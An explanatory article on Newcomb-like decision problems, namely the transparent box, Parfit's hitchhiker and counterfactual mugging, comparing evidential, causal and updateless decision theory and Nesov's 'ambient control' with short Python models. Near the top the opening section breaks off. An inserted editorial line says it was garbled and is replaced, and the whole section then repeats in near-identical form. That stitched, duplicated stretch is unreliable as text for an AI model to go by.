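# Newcomb-like problems whose setup depends on the agent's own choice

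## Newcomb's problem and descriptions that the agent can make false

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires. The agent must decide whether to take one box or two, after someone has predicted her decision and filled the boxes accordingly. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, according to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969 and returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). It is now one of many Newcomb-like problems, which are decision problems in which some part of the agent's situation came about because someone predicted, copied or otherwise tracked her choice.

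The setup of a decision problem is everything the problem states about the agent's situation before she chooses. Usually the setup can be true whatever she chooses. But in some Newcomb-like problems it includes a fact, such as "the box in front of you is full", that can be true only if she goes on to choose in a particular way. Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should reason in these problems. The disagreement is easier to follow after a look at the original Newcomb's problem, which does not have this feature.

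### The closed box

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe Newcomb's problem as follows in *Functional Decision Theory*. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor claims to have put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. It was correct in 99% of similar past predictions, and it has now left. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

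The 99% figure simplifies the calculations. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), Nozick imagined a being whose prediction would "almost certainly" be correct, but he gave no percentage.

There are four ways things can turn out:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Assume that the agent cares only about money and values each dollar equally. Two standard theories then give opposite advice.

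Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act that has the highest expected value conditional on her choosing it. Given that she one-boxes, the chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled box B is 99%. Given that she two-boxes, the chance that box B is full is only 1%, since the predictor would have had to make a mistake. So:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
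- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent who follows EDT therefore one-boxes, because one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. This would be true even if the predictor were far less accurate. With these prizes, the two expected payoffs are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%, so the agent would one-box with any predictor more accurate than that.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The predictor has left, and nothing the agent does now can put money into box B or take it out. So there is some probability p that the box is full, and p is the same number whichever act she considers:

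- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p. The agent doesn't need to estimate p, because in each column of the table, the bottom figure is $1,000 more than the top one. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so an agent who accepts it will usually find box B empty and go home with $1,000.

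Dominance arguments can go badly wrong. Schwarz's textbook gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would rather not have studied, so she concludes that not studying dominates and goes to the pub. But whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Dominance reasoning requires the possible states to be independent of the agent's acts, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about what "independent" should mean. In EDT, it means that the act gives the agent no evidence about the state, and in CDT, that the act has no causal influence on the state. A 1974 column in *Scientific American* reported that many readers had objected on evidential grounds that the dominance argument wrongly assumes that the contents of box B are probabilistically independent of the choice.

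Schwarz gives a memorable version of the two-boxers' answer.

The last sentence above is garbled and slips into the first person, so the full section below replaces everything before this line.

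## Newcomb's problem and descriptions that the agent can make false

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. The agent must decide whether to take one box or two after someone has predicted her choice and filled the boxes accordingly. The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, according to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. He returned to it in 1974 and 1993, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008). A Newcomb-like problem is a decision problem in which some part of the agent's situation came about because someone predicted, copied or otherwise tracked her choice.

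A decision problem's setup is everything it states about the agent's situation before she chooses. Normally the setup does not depend on her choice. But in some Newcomb-like problems, the setup includes a fact, such as "the box in front of you is full", that can be true only if the agent goes on to choose in a particular way. Decision theorists disagree about how to reason from such a setup. The disagreement is easier to follow after looking at the original Newcomb's problem, which does not have this feature.

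### The closed box

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe the problem this way in *Functional Decision Theory*. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor claims to have put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. It was correct in 99% of its similar past predictions, and it has now gone away. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

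The 99% figure is used to make the arithmetic easier. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) described a being whose prediction would "almost certainly" be correct, and gave no percentage.

There are four ways things can turn out:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Assume that the agent cares only about money and values each dollar equally. Two standard theories then lead to opposite choices.

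Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act that has the highest expected value conditional on her choosing it. Given that she one-boxes, the chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled box B is 99%. Given that she two-boxes, the chance that box B is full is only 1%, since the predictor would have had to make a mistake. So:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
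- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent who follows EDT therefore one-boxes, because one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. This would be true even with a far less accurate predictor. With these prizes, the two expected payoffs are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%, so the agent one-boxes whenever the predictor is more accurate than that.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The predictor has left, and nothing the agent does now can put money into box B or take it out. So there is some probability p that the box is full, and p is the same number whichever act she considers:

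- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p, so the agent doesn't need to estimate p. In each column of the table, the lower figure is $1,000 higher than the upper one. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so an agent who accepts it will usually find box B empty and receive $1,000.

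Schwarz's textbook gives an example of a dominance argument that goes badly wrong. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would rather not have studied, so not studying dominates. This is absurd, because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Dominance reasoning requires the columns of the decision table to be independent of the rows, and much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what "independent" should mean. Followers of EDT take it to mean that the act is no evidence about the column, while followers of CDT take it to mean that the act has no causal influence on the column. In 1974, *Scientific American* reported that many readers had written in with the evidential complaint that the dominance argument treats the contents of box B as probabilistically independent of the choice, when they aren't.

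Two-boxers can reply with a story that is also in Schwarz's textbook. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and knows what is in box B. The friend will signal which choice would leave the agent richer. That signal will be "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows this before any signal arrives, so there is no reason to wait for it. One-boxers usually answer that nearly everyone who one-boxed got a million. Two-boxers respond that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class doesn't make them rich.

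In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and defend two-boxing on other grounds. Schwarz sees no consensus on Newcomb's problem after more than fifty years.

### Learning and supposing

The two sums rely on different meanings of "if". An agent can ask what she would believe on *learning* that something is true, or she can *suppose* that it were true and ask what would follow.

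In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a sensible woman can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Learning that she took the $1 changes a listener's picture of the rest of the scene, because she must have had a reason. Perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. Asking what would have happened if she had taken the $1 is different, because it keeps the scene as it actually was. There is no strange man, so she would just be $99 poorer.

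EDT uses the learning "if". The agent imagines finding out that she one-boxed, revises her whole picture of the world to fit, and concludes that box B is probably full. CDT uses one version of the supposing "if", in which the agent changes the act and whatever it causes but leaves everything else alone, including the contents of box B. Gibbard and Harper (1981) start from this kind of conditional in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They write that when someone weighs a major decision, it is rational to ask what would happen if she performed each act.

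One-boxers have attacked two-boxing on this point. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that an agent who expects to two-box can justify doing so only by the aim of getting more than she would get if she were to one-box. That aim makes sense only when the "if" introduces a supposition.

An agent cannot work out what to believe on learning something to which she gives probability zero, because the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who is already certain that she will two-box therefore cannot do the EDT calculation for one-boxing. She can still suppose that she one-boxes, since people can suppose things they know to be false, but what she may hold fixed while supposing it is a separate question.

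### The open box

An *observation* is what the agent sees before she chooses, an *act* is what she then does, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. In the original problem, box B looks the same whether it is full or empty, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an act.

The 1974 column already raised the question of what to choose if other people could see into the box from the far side. In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent herself can see into both boxes before she chooses, so she knows what the predictor decided. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing that both boxes are full*. The payoffs are the same as in the table above, but the agent now knows which column she is in. If box B is full, she chooses between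 $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and if it is empty, she chooses between nothing and $1,000.

Here acts and policies come apart. There are two possible observations and two acts for each, which makes four policies: always take one box, always take both, take one only when box B is full, or take one only when it is empty. The predictor's rule concerns just one part of the policy, the response to a full box. (Which of the four policies can ever meet a full box is a question for the next section.)

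Parfit's hitchhiker has nearly the same structure. Parfit (1984) tells the original version in the first person in *Reasons and Persons*. The narrator's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises a great reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what will be worse for himself. Once home, he would gain nothing by paying. The driver can tell that he would not pay, and leaves him there for the night.

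The stakes are higher in Yudkowsky and Soares's later version. The agent is dying, and the driver, who detects lies with 99% accuracy, asks for $1,000 from a cash machine in the city. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. In the wiki page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver can detect lies because he is an expert on facial expressions. The page adds that his motive is at least understandable, unlike that of a being who fills boxes. In another wiki page with the same title, he asks for only $100.

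With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the agent loses $1,000,000 if the driver leaves her in the desert, $1,000 if she reaches the city and pays, and nothing if she reaches the city and doesn't pay. Adding $1,001,000 to each outcome gives $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, which are three of the four payoffs in the transparent problem. The fourth, $0 for turning down the $1,000 when box B is empty, has no counterpart because an agent left in the desert has no such choice to make.

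### Who can see the million?

Suppose the predictor is *perfect*, meaning that it cannot err, and an agent called Ruth would take both boxes if she saw the million. Ruth reads the transparent problem, which includes the words "you see the million". By this description, Box B is full, so the predictor must have forecast that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. Since the predictor cannot err and she does see two full boxes, she leaves the $1,000 behind. This contradicts the assumption that she would take both boxes if she saw the million.

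A perfect predictor would never show Ruth the million. What, then, is she supposed to imagine?

The closed box causes no such trouble. A perfect predictor does rule out two cells of the table there, since nobody can walk away with $1,001,000 or with $0. But the setup leaves open which column the agent is in, so it is true of everyone who faces the problem, whatever she chooses. Opening the box adds a fact to the setup, and for some agents that fact cannot hold. (If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, Ruth might see the million through its mistake, and the description is merely unlikely.)

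An agent who would leave the $1,000 behind can stand in front of two full boxes without any contradiction, so it would be too quick to dismiss the problem as contradictory. The situation is *conditionally consistent*, meaning that some agents could be in it and others could not, because of how they would act in it. Ruth can't tell which group she belongs to just by rereading the description, because she would need to know what she would choose, which is what she is trying to work out.

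When Ruth compares her options, she knows that one-boxing gets her $1,000,000, but she has no clear figure for two-boxing. The obvious figure is $1,001,000, but no one can collect that sum from a perfect predictor. People like Ruth who take both boxes get $1,000, but they do so after seeing an empty box, and hers is full. Neither kind of "if" settles the figure. If Ruth is certain that the predictor is perfect and that the box is full, then two-boxing has probability zero for her, and she can learn nothing by conditioning on it. If she supposes that she takes both boxes and holds the contents of box B fixed, she gets $1,001,000, but her supposition then implies that the perfect predictor has made a mistake. The hitchhiker whose driver cannot misread a face has the same problem when she has reached the city and considers keeping her money.

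There are four main answers. On one view, Ruth's choice determines which situation is real, so taking both boxes would make it the case that she never saw the million. Others say that the problem is about how she would respond to an input, the sight of two full boxes, and that this question has an answer even if she never sees such boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent must sometimes reason about the impossible, using *counterpossibles*, which are conditionals whose "if" clause is logically impossible. Still others keep the description fixed. They hold that the million is there by stipulation and that Ruth should choose on that basis, whatever this implies about the predictor.

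## The view that the agent decides which situation is real

Ruth sees a million dollars in box B, but it is unclear how much she would get by taking both boxes. Some decision theorists would say she would get only the $1,000 in the other box. They reason that her choice determines whether the scene in front of her ever happened. If she is someone who takes both boxes on seeing a full box B, the perfect predictor knew it and left box B empty, so the scene never happened. If she is someone who takes only box B, it did.

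The argument for this view starts from the output of a computer program that takes no input. Nobody can change that output, but Vladimir Nesov argued in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), a post on the online forum LessWrong, that an agent can still control it. The post built on earlier work by Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev.

### A world with no slot for the choice

Most decision problems have a slot for the choice. The problem gives the outcome as a function of the act, and the agent looks for the act with the best outcome. Nesov takes the slot away. He starts from Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem, which comes to this:

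```
def world():
    box_A = 1000
    box_B = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box_B + (box_A if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Here `agent()` is another program, which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. `world()` runs it twice. One run represents the prediction and determines what goes into box B, and the other represents the agent's actual choice. `world()` then returns the agent's winnings, which are $1,000,000 if `agent()` returns 1 and $1,000 if it returns 2.

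Neither program takes any input, so each has only one possible output, determined by its code. Nesov calls these constant programs. A programmer could replace both calls to `agent()` with the agent's code. Then `world()` would be a single block of code that always returns the same number, and nobody could point to the part that the agent controls.

Nesov's next version, `world2()`, differs in one line:

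```
    box_B = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
```

The predictor now has its own program, `agent2()`. It always gives the same answer as `agent()`, and the agent knows this, but the two programs may have nothing else in common. Suppose the agent searches `world2()` for its own code and assumes that it controls only the places where that code appears. It will find its code only in the last line, so it will treat the contents of box B as given and reason that returning 2 adds $1,000 whatever `agent2()` returns. This is the dominance argument for two-boxing, and an agent that follows it gets $1,000.

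A commenter, Drahflow, asked Nesov why the agent couldn't test its options by replacing the call to `agent()` with 1 and running the world, doing the same with 2, and picking the better result. This works for `world()`, but Nesov replied that in `world2()`, replacing the call to `agent()` leaves the predictor's program unchanged.

The last version, `world3(action)`, brings back the slot for the agent's action. The world program uses this input in its last line, while the predictor still runs `agent2()`. The problem is the same as in `world2()`, but the code now makes one of the two ways the agent's decision matters explicit, and a reader is likely to overlook the other. Nesov calls this explicit dependence bias. His remedy is to plug `agent()` into the slot, forget where it was inserted, and make the agent work out from scratch what depends on its decision. The agent can do this even if the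 world program never calls `agent()`, since a differently written program with the same output could also produce the act in front of the boxes.

Nesov wants the agent to use definitions of itself and of the world to infer what depends on its choice, instead of being told in the problem statement. The transparent Newcomb problem is misleading in much the same way as `world3()`. When Ruth reads "you see the million", she may treat the million as given and look elsewhere for what her choice affects.

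### Settling what the code has already fixed

Nesov argues that the agent still has something to decide even if the code fixes the output of `world2()`, because a fact can be fixed without the agent being able to work it out. The agent knows some facts about the programs and can prove more, but it normally can't prove what it will return, because it hasn't finished deciding. It can't infer whether the sentence "`agent()` returns 1" is true, but it can make it true by returning 1. Whatever follows logically from that sentence then becomes true as well, including facts about box B. This is *logical dependence*, in which one fact follows from another by logic or computation, whether or not either causes the other.

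*Possibility and Could-ness*, another LessWrong post, explains the everyday word "could" in a similar way. A simple planning program has to label its basic actions as reachable, or it would have nothing to search through. It then labels other states as reachable if some action leads to them, and uses a different label for states it has ruled out. People who hear that the world is deterministic tend to label every action except one as ruled out, and then wonder how they can be free to choose.

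For an agent in `world2()`, deciding means looking for a proof of a sentence like this one:

- if `agent()` = 1, then `world2()` = 1,000,000, *and* if `agent()` = 2, then `world2()` = 1,000.

The proof has two cases. If `agent()` returns 1, `agent2()` also returns 1, because the two always agree, so box B contains the million and the last line adds nothing. If `agent()` returns 2, `agent2()` also returns 2, box B is empty, and the last line adds $1,000. The agent compares the two figures and returns 1. Nesov calls the proved sentence a *moral argument* because proving it justifies an action, though it has nothing to do with ethics.

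In formal logic, an "if … then" sentence counts as true whenever its "if" clause is false. Since the agent returns 1, the half of the sentence about returning 2 is trivially true, and would be true with any other number in place of 1,000. It therefore seems odd that the agent should pay attention to the number it happened to prove.

Nesov replies that the agent can't tell which half is trivial. If it could prove both that returning 2 leads to $1,000 and that it leads to $2,000, it could conclude that it will not return 2, which it normally can't know before it decides. So each option looks to the agent like a consistent world with a definite payoff, although only one is. If the agent one-boxes, "`world2()` returns 1,000" contradicts the code, but the agent can't discover the contradiction while it is still choosing.

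All of this is relative to what the agent can prove. Will Sawin noted in a comment on Nesov's post that an outsider who understands the agent better than it understands itself could prove what it will do. The argument also depends on the agent finding the sensible figure for the act it will reject, which it doesn't always do (see "Whether the dependence can be derived without false results").

A dispute on LessWrong shows why the agent needs the rejected option to look consistent. *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem* defends one-boxing by deleting the two outcomes that a perfect predictor rules out from the payoff table, so the agent never considers them. A commenter answered with a parody borrowed from Gary Drescher, in which a rational person never steps in front of traffic, so she can't be hit by a car, so she may as well cross the road. The reasoning in the parody fails because she is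 safe only as long as she refuses to cross, and it uses her safety as a reason to cross. The commenter was distinguishing outcomes that are impossible whatever the agent does from those that are impossible only because she will never take the act that leads to them. She has to be able to think about the second kind in order to keep avoiding them.

*Decisions are not about changing the world* takes a similar view, except that the agent settles nothing and merely learns which world she lives in. In one of its examples, twins must each cooperate or defect, and they are bound to choose alike. The possible world in which both cooperate is worth $1,000,000, and the one in which both defect is worth $1,000. On this view, we have to wait and see which world is theirs, which doesn't help an agent who hasn't decided yet. Nesov's agent also learns which world it is in, but it does so by finishing a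 calculation whose result depends on which of two figures is bigger. This makes it easier to say what decision theory is for, since a better way of calculating leads to a better world.

### From acts to policies

Nesov calls all this *ambient control*. He writes, "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere." The agent controls the world from wherever its decision has logical consequences, and part of its task is finding out where that is.

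Nesov traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested that a decision could control the world at more points than the agent's actual location. This left open who should decide where those points are. Wei Dai was the first to describe an agent that infers them itself, in his *updateless decision theory* (UDT), though he left this to an unspecified component he called a mathematical intuition module. Slepnev then wrote an explicit algorithm for one hard case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. His program proves what it needs to prove and cooperates. Nesov thinks this matters because it shows that an agent can find moral arguments in a problem where they aren't obvious.

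LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* describes Nesov's version as a variant of UDT that replaces the intuition module with first-order logic, a standard formal language for proofs. It says that ambient decision theory emphasises how an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines, while UDT emphasises avoiding the mistake of treating something one has learned as settled when one's choice can still affect it.

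Nesov's programs contain no observations, so they can't represent an agent who looks into a box. He addressed this in the comments under his post, where he described an agent who can make observations as "unconditionally making a single conditional choice". Such an agent returns a policy instead of 1 or 2. Followers of UDT choose the policy that looks best before any observation, and then carry it out whatever they see. In Abram Demski's words, they "evaluate expected utility of policies according to the prior", which is the set of probabilities that the agent starts with.

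### Four policies for the open box

Under the standard rule for the transparent problem, the predictor considers only how the agent would respond to a full box. If the predictor is perfect, box B is full when the agent's policy is to take one box in that case, and empty when the policy is to take both. The contents of box B and the policy's response to seeing them then determine what the policy earns.

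| Policy | On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | one box | one box | full box | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | both boxes | both boxes | empty box | $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | one box | both boxes | full box | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if empty | both boxes | one box | empty box | $0 |

The agent sees a full box under only two of the four policies, and both require leaving the $1,000 in that case. So no row contains the $1,001,000 that Ruth was tempted to write down for two-boxing.

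The last row describes a contrarian, discussed in a comment under *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, who always does the opposite of what the predictor seems to expect. A predictor who reveals its forecast to such an agent is often bound to be wrong. But here the forecast is only about what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The predictor foresees that she would take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The predictor has made no mistake, because it never forecast what she would do on seeing an empty box.

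Two policies tie for first place. They differ only in their response to an empty box, and neither of them ever sees one. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time about the response to a full box, the tie breaks by a small margin:

- One-box only if full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- Always one-box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Always two-box: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.
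- One-box only if empty: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010.

Ruth now has her missing figure. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing them full gets $1,000, or nothing if she would also turn down the $1,000 on seeing an empty box. An agent who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full gets $1 million.

### Can Ruth be in a situation that isn't real?

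Ruth will probably object that she can *see* the money, while the $1,000 in the table goes to someone looking at an empty box.

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a LessWrong post about Parfit's hitchhiker, raises a similar objection. It asks what it could mean for an agent to commit to not paying in town if the driver never takes people like her there. Perhaps she is committing to making the situation impossible, but the post argues that if she is already in the situation, it must surely be possible.

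A commenter under the post rejected that last step. People can reason about impossible situations, and some of these situations contain agents who are also reasoning. Those agents can't tell whether their situation is possible unless something in it reveals this. An agent who always concludes "I am here, so this is possible" will be wrong in every impossible situation.

Being wrong in a situation that never happens can do harm if something in a real situation depends on it. Before the real predictor decides whether to fill box B, it has to work out what Ruth would do on seeing a full box. If she would think "the money is there, so I may as well take both", the predictor leaves the box empty, and the way she would have reasoned in front of a full box costs her almost a million dollars.

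The commenter added that what an agent does in a situation sometimes determines whether the situation is possible. An agent who understands this can aim to make the situation she seems to be in possible or impossible. On this view, when Ruth sees a full box, she should ask which choice would make it true that she sees one, and whether she wants that to be true. She does, so she should leave the $1,000.

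A cautious reader might prefer to say that Ruth could be a simulation. If the predictor works by running a detailed copy of her, the copy really does see a full box, even if the box isn't real, and Ruth can't rule out that she is the copy. A commenter under *decision theory and the irrelevance of impossible outcomes* noted that this brings even causal decision theorists roughly into line with UDT, because the copy's choice does cause the predictor to fill the box. This version is easier to believe, but it doesn't work for predictors that don't run a copy, such as a driver who reads a hitchhiker's face. The argument about impossible situations still applies to those predictors, because it needs only a fact about how Ruth would respond.

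Commenters on *"Fake Options"* argue at length about whether anyone should accept this argument. They use a different filling rule, in which the predictor goes by what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* box. One says that the agent should therefore take the empty box and leave the $1,000, because an agent who is ready to do that will never see an empty box. Another answers that the agent is looking at one: "The 'never' has already happened." In this commenter's view, if the predictor is infallible, the agent will have to take both boxes, and if it isn't, she should learn from the evidence and take the $1,000. The first commenter replies that the agent has no evidence against the predictor until she has left the $1,000 behind, and by then she can't change her mind. She also can't plan to do one thing in the hypothetical case and another in the real one, because the two look identical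 to her.

Neither persuades the other. They disagree about whether seeing something entitles an agent to treat it as a fact, not so much about the logic. Ruth's certainty that she is really there is the best evidence she could have. But if the predictor works out how she would react to a full box, it has to include that certainty in the calculation, along with everything she would infer from it. So her certainty can't help her tell whether the box is real. This reply is strong for an agent whose reasoning is only a calculation, but a reader who thinks Ruth's conscious experience proves that she exists, in a way no calculation about her could, will find it much weaker.

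### Taking the agent out of the world

The commenter under *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* also described a way to compare options without running into a contradiction. It has two steps.

1. The agent looks for herself in the worlds she cares about and removes every instance that she finds. This leaves a world with holes in it, which the commenter calls a *dependence*. If she were to put herself back into the holes, she would get a world equivalent to the original.
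2. She puts one option into all the holes and works out what happens, and then does the same with the next option. If she will observe something before she acts, then each option is a whole policy.

The transparent problem has two holes for the agent's policy, one inside the predictor's forecast and one in front of the boxes. If "always two-box" goes into both, the predictor forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing box B full, so box B is empty. The agent sees this, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The rest of the table comes from doing the same with the other three policies.

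The hitchhiker problem works the same way. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, the hitchhiker loses 50 units of value by paying and 1,000,000 by being left in the desert. The same choice goes into both the driver's forecast and her act in town, so "pay" gets her a ride and "don't pay" leaves her in the desert. She can't get a ride without paying, because that would require a forecast of "pay" and an act of "don't pay".

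Ruth's contradiction came from keeping in the world both a woman who takes both boxes and a perfect predictor's forecast that she won't. Once her decision procedure is removed, nothing left in the world implies what she will do, so she can insert any option without contradiction.

This method handles perfect predictors easily because a perfect predictor's forecast is equivalent to the agent, which makes it another place where she finds herself. The commenter expects trouble from imperfect predictors, whose forecasts aren't equivalent to her. The post treats imperfect predictors as the easier case. It describes a driver who draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives anyone a lift if the number is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if the driver draws 120, it is easy to imagine that he drew 1, so there is a consistent story in which a hitchhiker who never pays gets to town. The two views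 differ because the post's approach requires a possible world in which the agent can imagine the act she will reject, and the chance of error provides one. The removal method doesn't require such a world, but applying it requires knowing exactly where the agent is, which is harder to say when the prediction is imperfect.

The poster was not convinced, and asked the commenter what the method has to do with real hitchhikers. A hitchhiker who would never pay gets no lift, so she never has a chance to pay or refuse. The poster wanted to know what "don't pay" describes about her while she is still in the desert. The commenter replied that the method doesn't attribute any decision to her when it finds her in the world. It only finds the places where her decision matters, and the options come later. This explains why the method avoids contradictions, but it doesn't answer the poster's question,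 since the driver must be responding to something about her. The poster's own answer is that the driver responds to what she would do given a certain input, even one she could never receive.

The commenter admitted that most of the difficulty is in the first step. An agent who counts too many things as instances of herself will include some in places where she has no influence, and one who counts too few will overlook the instance in the predictor.

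### A coin that the choice cannot affect

Followers of UDT also give a surprising answer to *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for, say, $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her, say, $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the $100.

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent who follows UDT therefore hands over $100, although she knows she will get nothing for it.

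This case differs from the transparent problem, although in both the agent gives up money in front of her because of a prediction about what she would do. Ruth could say that if she took both boxes, the full box would never have been there. The agent who owes $100 can't say the same about the coin. It lands tails half the time both for people who pay and for people who refuse, so both kinds of people face the request. If she refuses, her situation is still real, and she is $100 richer than if she had paid.

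A comment under *decision theory and the irrelevance of impossible outcomes* points out that the $10,000 becomes impossible only when the agent learns how the coin landed. Anyone who wants to ignore impossible outcomes must therefore say whether they mean impossible from the start or impossible by the time the agent decides. The commenter adds that the argument from simulation supports paying, but the post's argument from impossible outcomes doesn't.

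The case for paying needs a different basis. Followers of UDT judge the policy by the agent's prior, the probabilities she had before the toss, so they still give half the weight to heads after she knows that it was tails. A defender of paying has to explain why the agent should care about a result that didn't happen and that she couldn't have brought about.

The same demand arises in the transparent problem if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. If it is 99% accurate, one in a hundred people who would take both boxes sees a full box and can get $1,001,000. Under UDT, she should still leave the $1,000 behind, because the policy of taking one box has the higher expected payoff before she looks. But she can no longer say that taking both boxes would mean she had never seen the million.

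## The view that agents respond to inputs, not to situations

Every row of the policy table for the open box includes a response to something the agent never sees. For Ruth, this is her response to a full box B. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris Leong asks what a fact like "Ruth would take both boxes" could be about, given that the full box is impossible for her. He answers that it describes her response to an input.

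### Why "she is in town" proves too much

A driver who predicts perfectly gives lifts only to hitchhikers who will pay him in town. Paula always pays, and Nora never does. The obvious way to define the driver's forecast about Nora is to suppose she is in town and work out what she does there.

But the setup implies that Nora never gets to town, so this supposition contradicts it. In standard logic, anything at all follows from a contradiction, a rule that logicians call the principle of explosion. The proof takes four lines:

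1. Nora is in town. (This is the supposition.)
2. So either Nora is in town or she pays the driver. (An "or" sentence is true if either half is.)
3. Nora is not in town. (This follows from the setup.)
4. So she pays the driver.

The same four lines work for "she doesn't pay the driver", or for any other sentence. A driver who forecast in this way could prove both that Nora would pay and that she wouldn't.

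A further problem is that each impossible situation implies all the others, so they are logically equivalent. Leong pointed out in the comments that if an agent's choice depended only on the situation, and equivalent situations counted as the same, the agent could have only one response to all of them. It would have to treat the impossible situation in town the same way as the impossible situation with the full box.

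One commenter saw no difficulty here, for the reason given in *Decisions are not about changing the world*: there is no possible world in which a two-boxer wins against a perfect predictor, or in which a hitchhiker gets a lift and doesn't pay. Leong replied that it is still hard to say what the driver predicts about Nora. This seems right, since it is the driver's prediction that rules those worlds out. Leong also considered a driver who asks what Nora would do if she thought he could make mistakes, but she might behave differently towards a driver she believed to be perfect.

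### Feeding Nora an input

Leong's remedy is to ask what Nora would do if she received the same input as someone in town. Her input is the information that reaches her, such as the sight of streets and a cash machine. Every real agent responds to any input in some way, even if only by doing nothing or crashing. Nora could be given this input without contradiction, even if she could never be in town.

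To make this precise, Leong describes the possible worlds but leaves out all facts about how the hitchhiker decides. There are three such worlds, each with its own sequence of observations and a number as a label:

| What the hitchhiker observes | Label | Paula's response | Nora's response | Who can be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, at the start | 1 | no payment to decide on | no payment to decide on | both |
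| Desert, then town | 2 | pays | doesn't pay | Paula |
| Desert, then desert again | 3 | no payment to decide on | no payment to decide on | Nora |

Each hitchhiker has two algorithms. The first turns a sequence of observations into a label and is the same for everyone. The second turns the label into an act and differs between Paula and Nora. Leong uses a number as the label because the number 2 isn't contradictory for anyone, whereas a full description of the second world, in which the driver has correctly foreseen payment, would be contradictory for Nora.

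The driver can now make his forecast about Nora:

1. He finds a hitchhiker who could be in town, such as Paula.
2. He takes the observations that Paula would make there: desert, then town.
3. He converts them into the label 2.
4. He gives this label to Nora's decision algorithm, which returns "don't pay".

So he leaves her in the desert, and nobody has had to suppose that she is in town.

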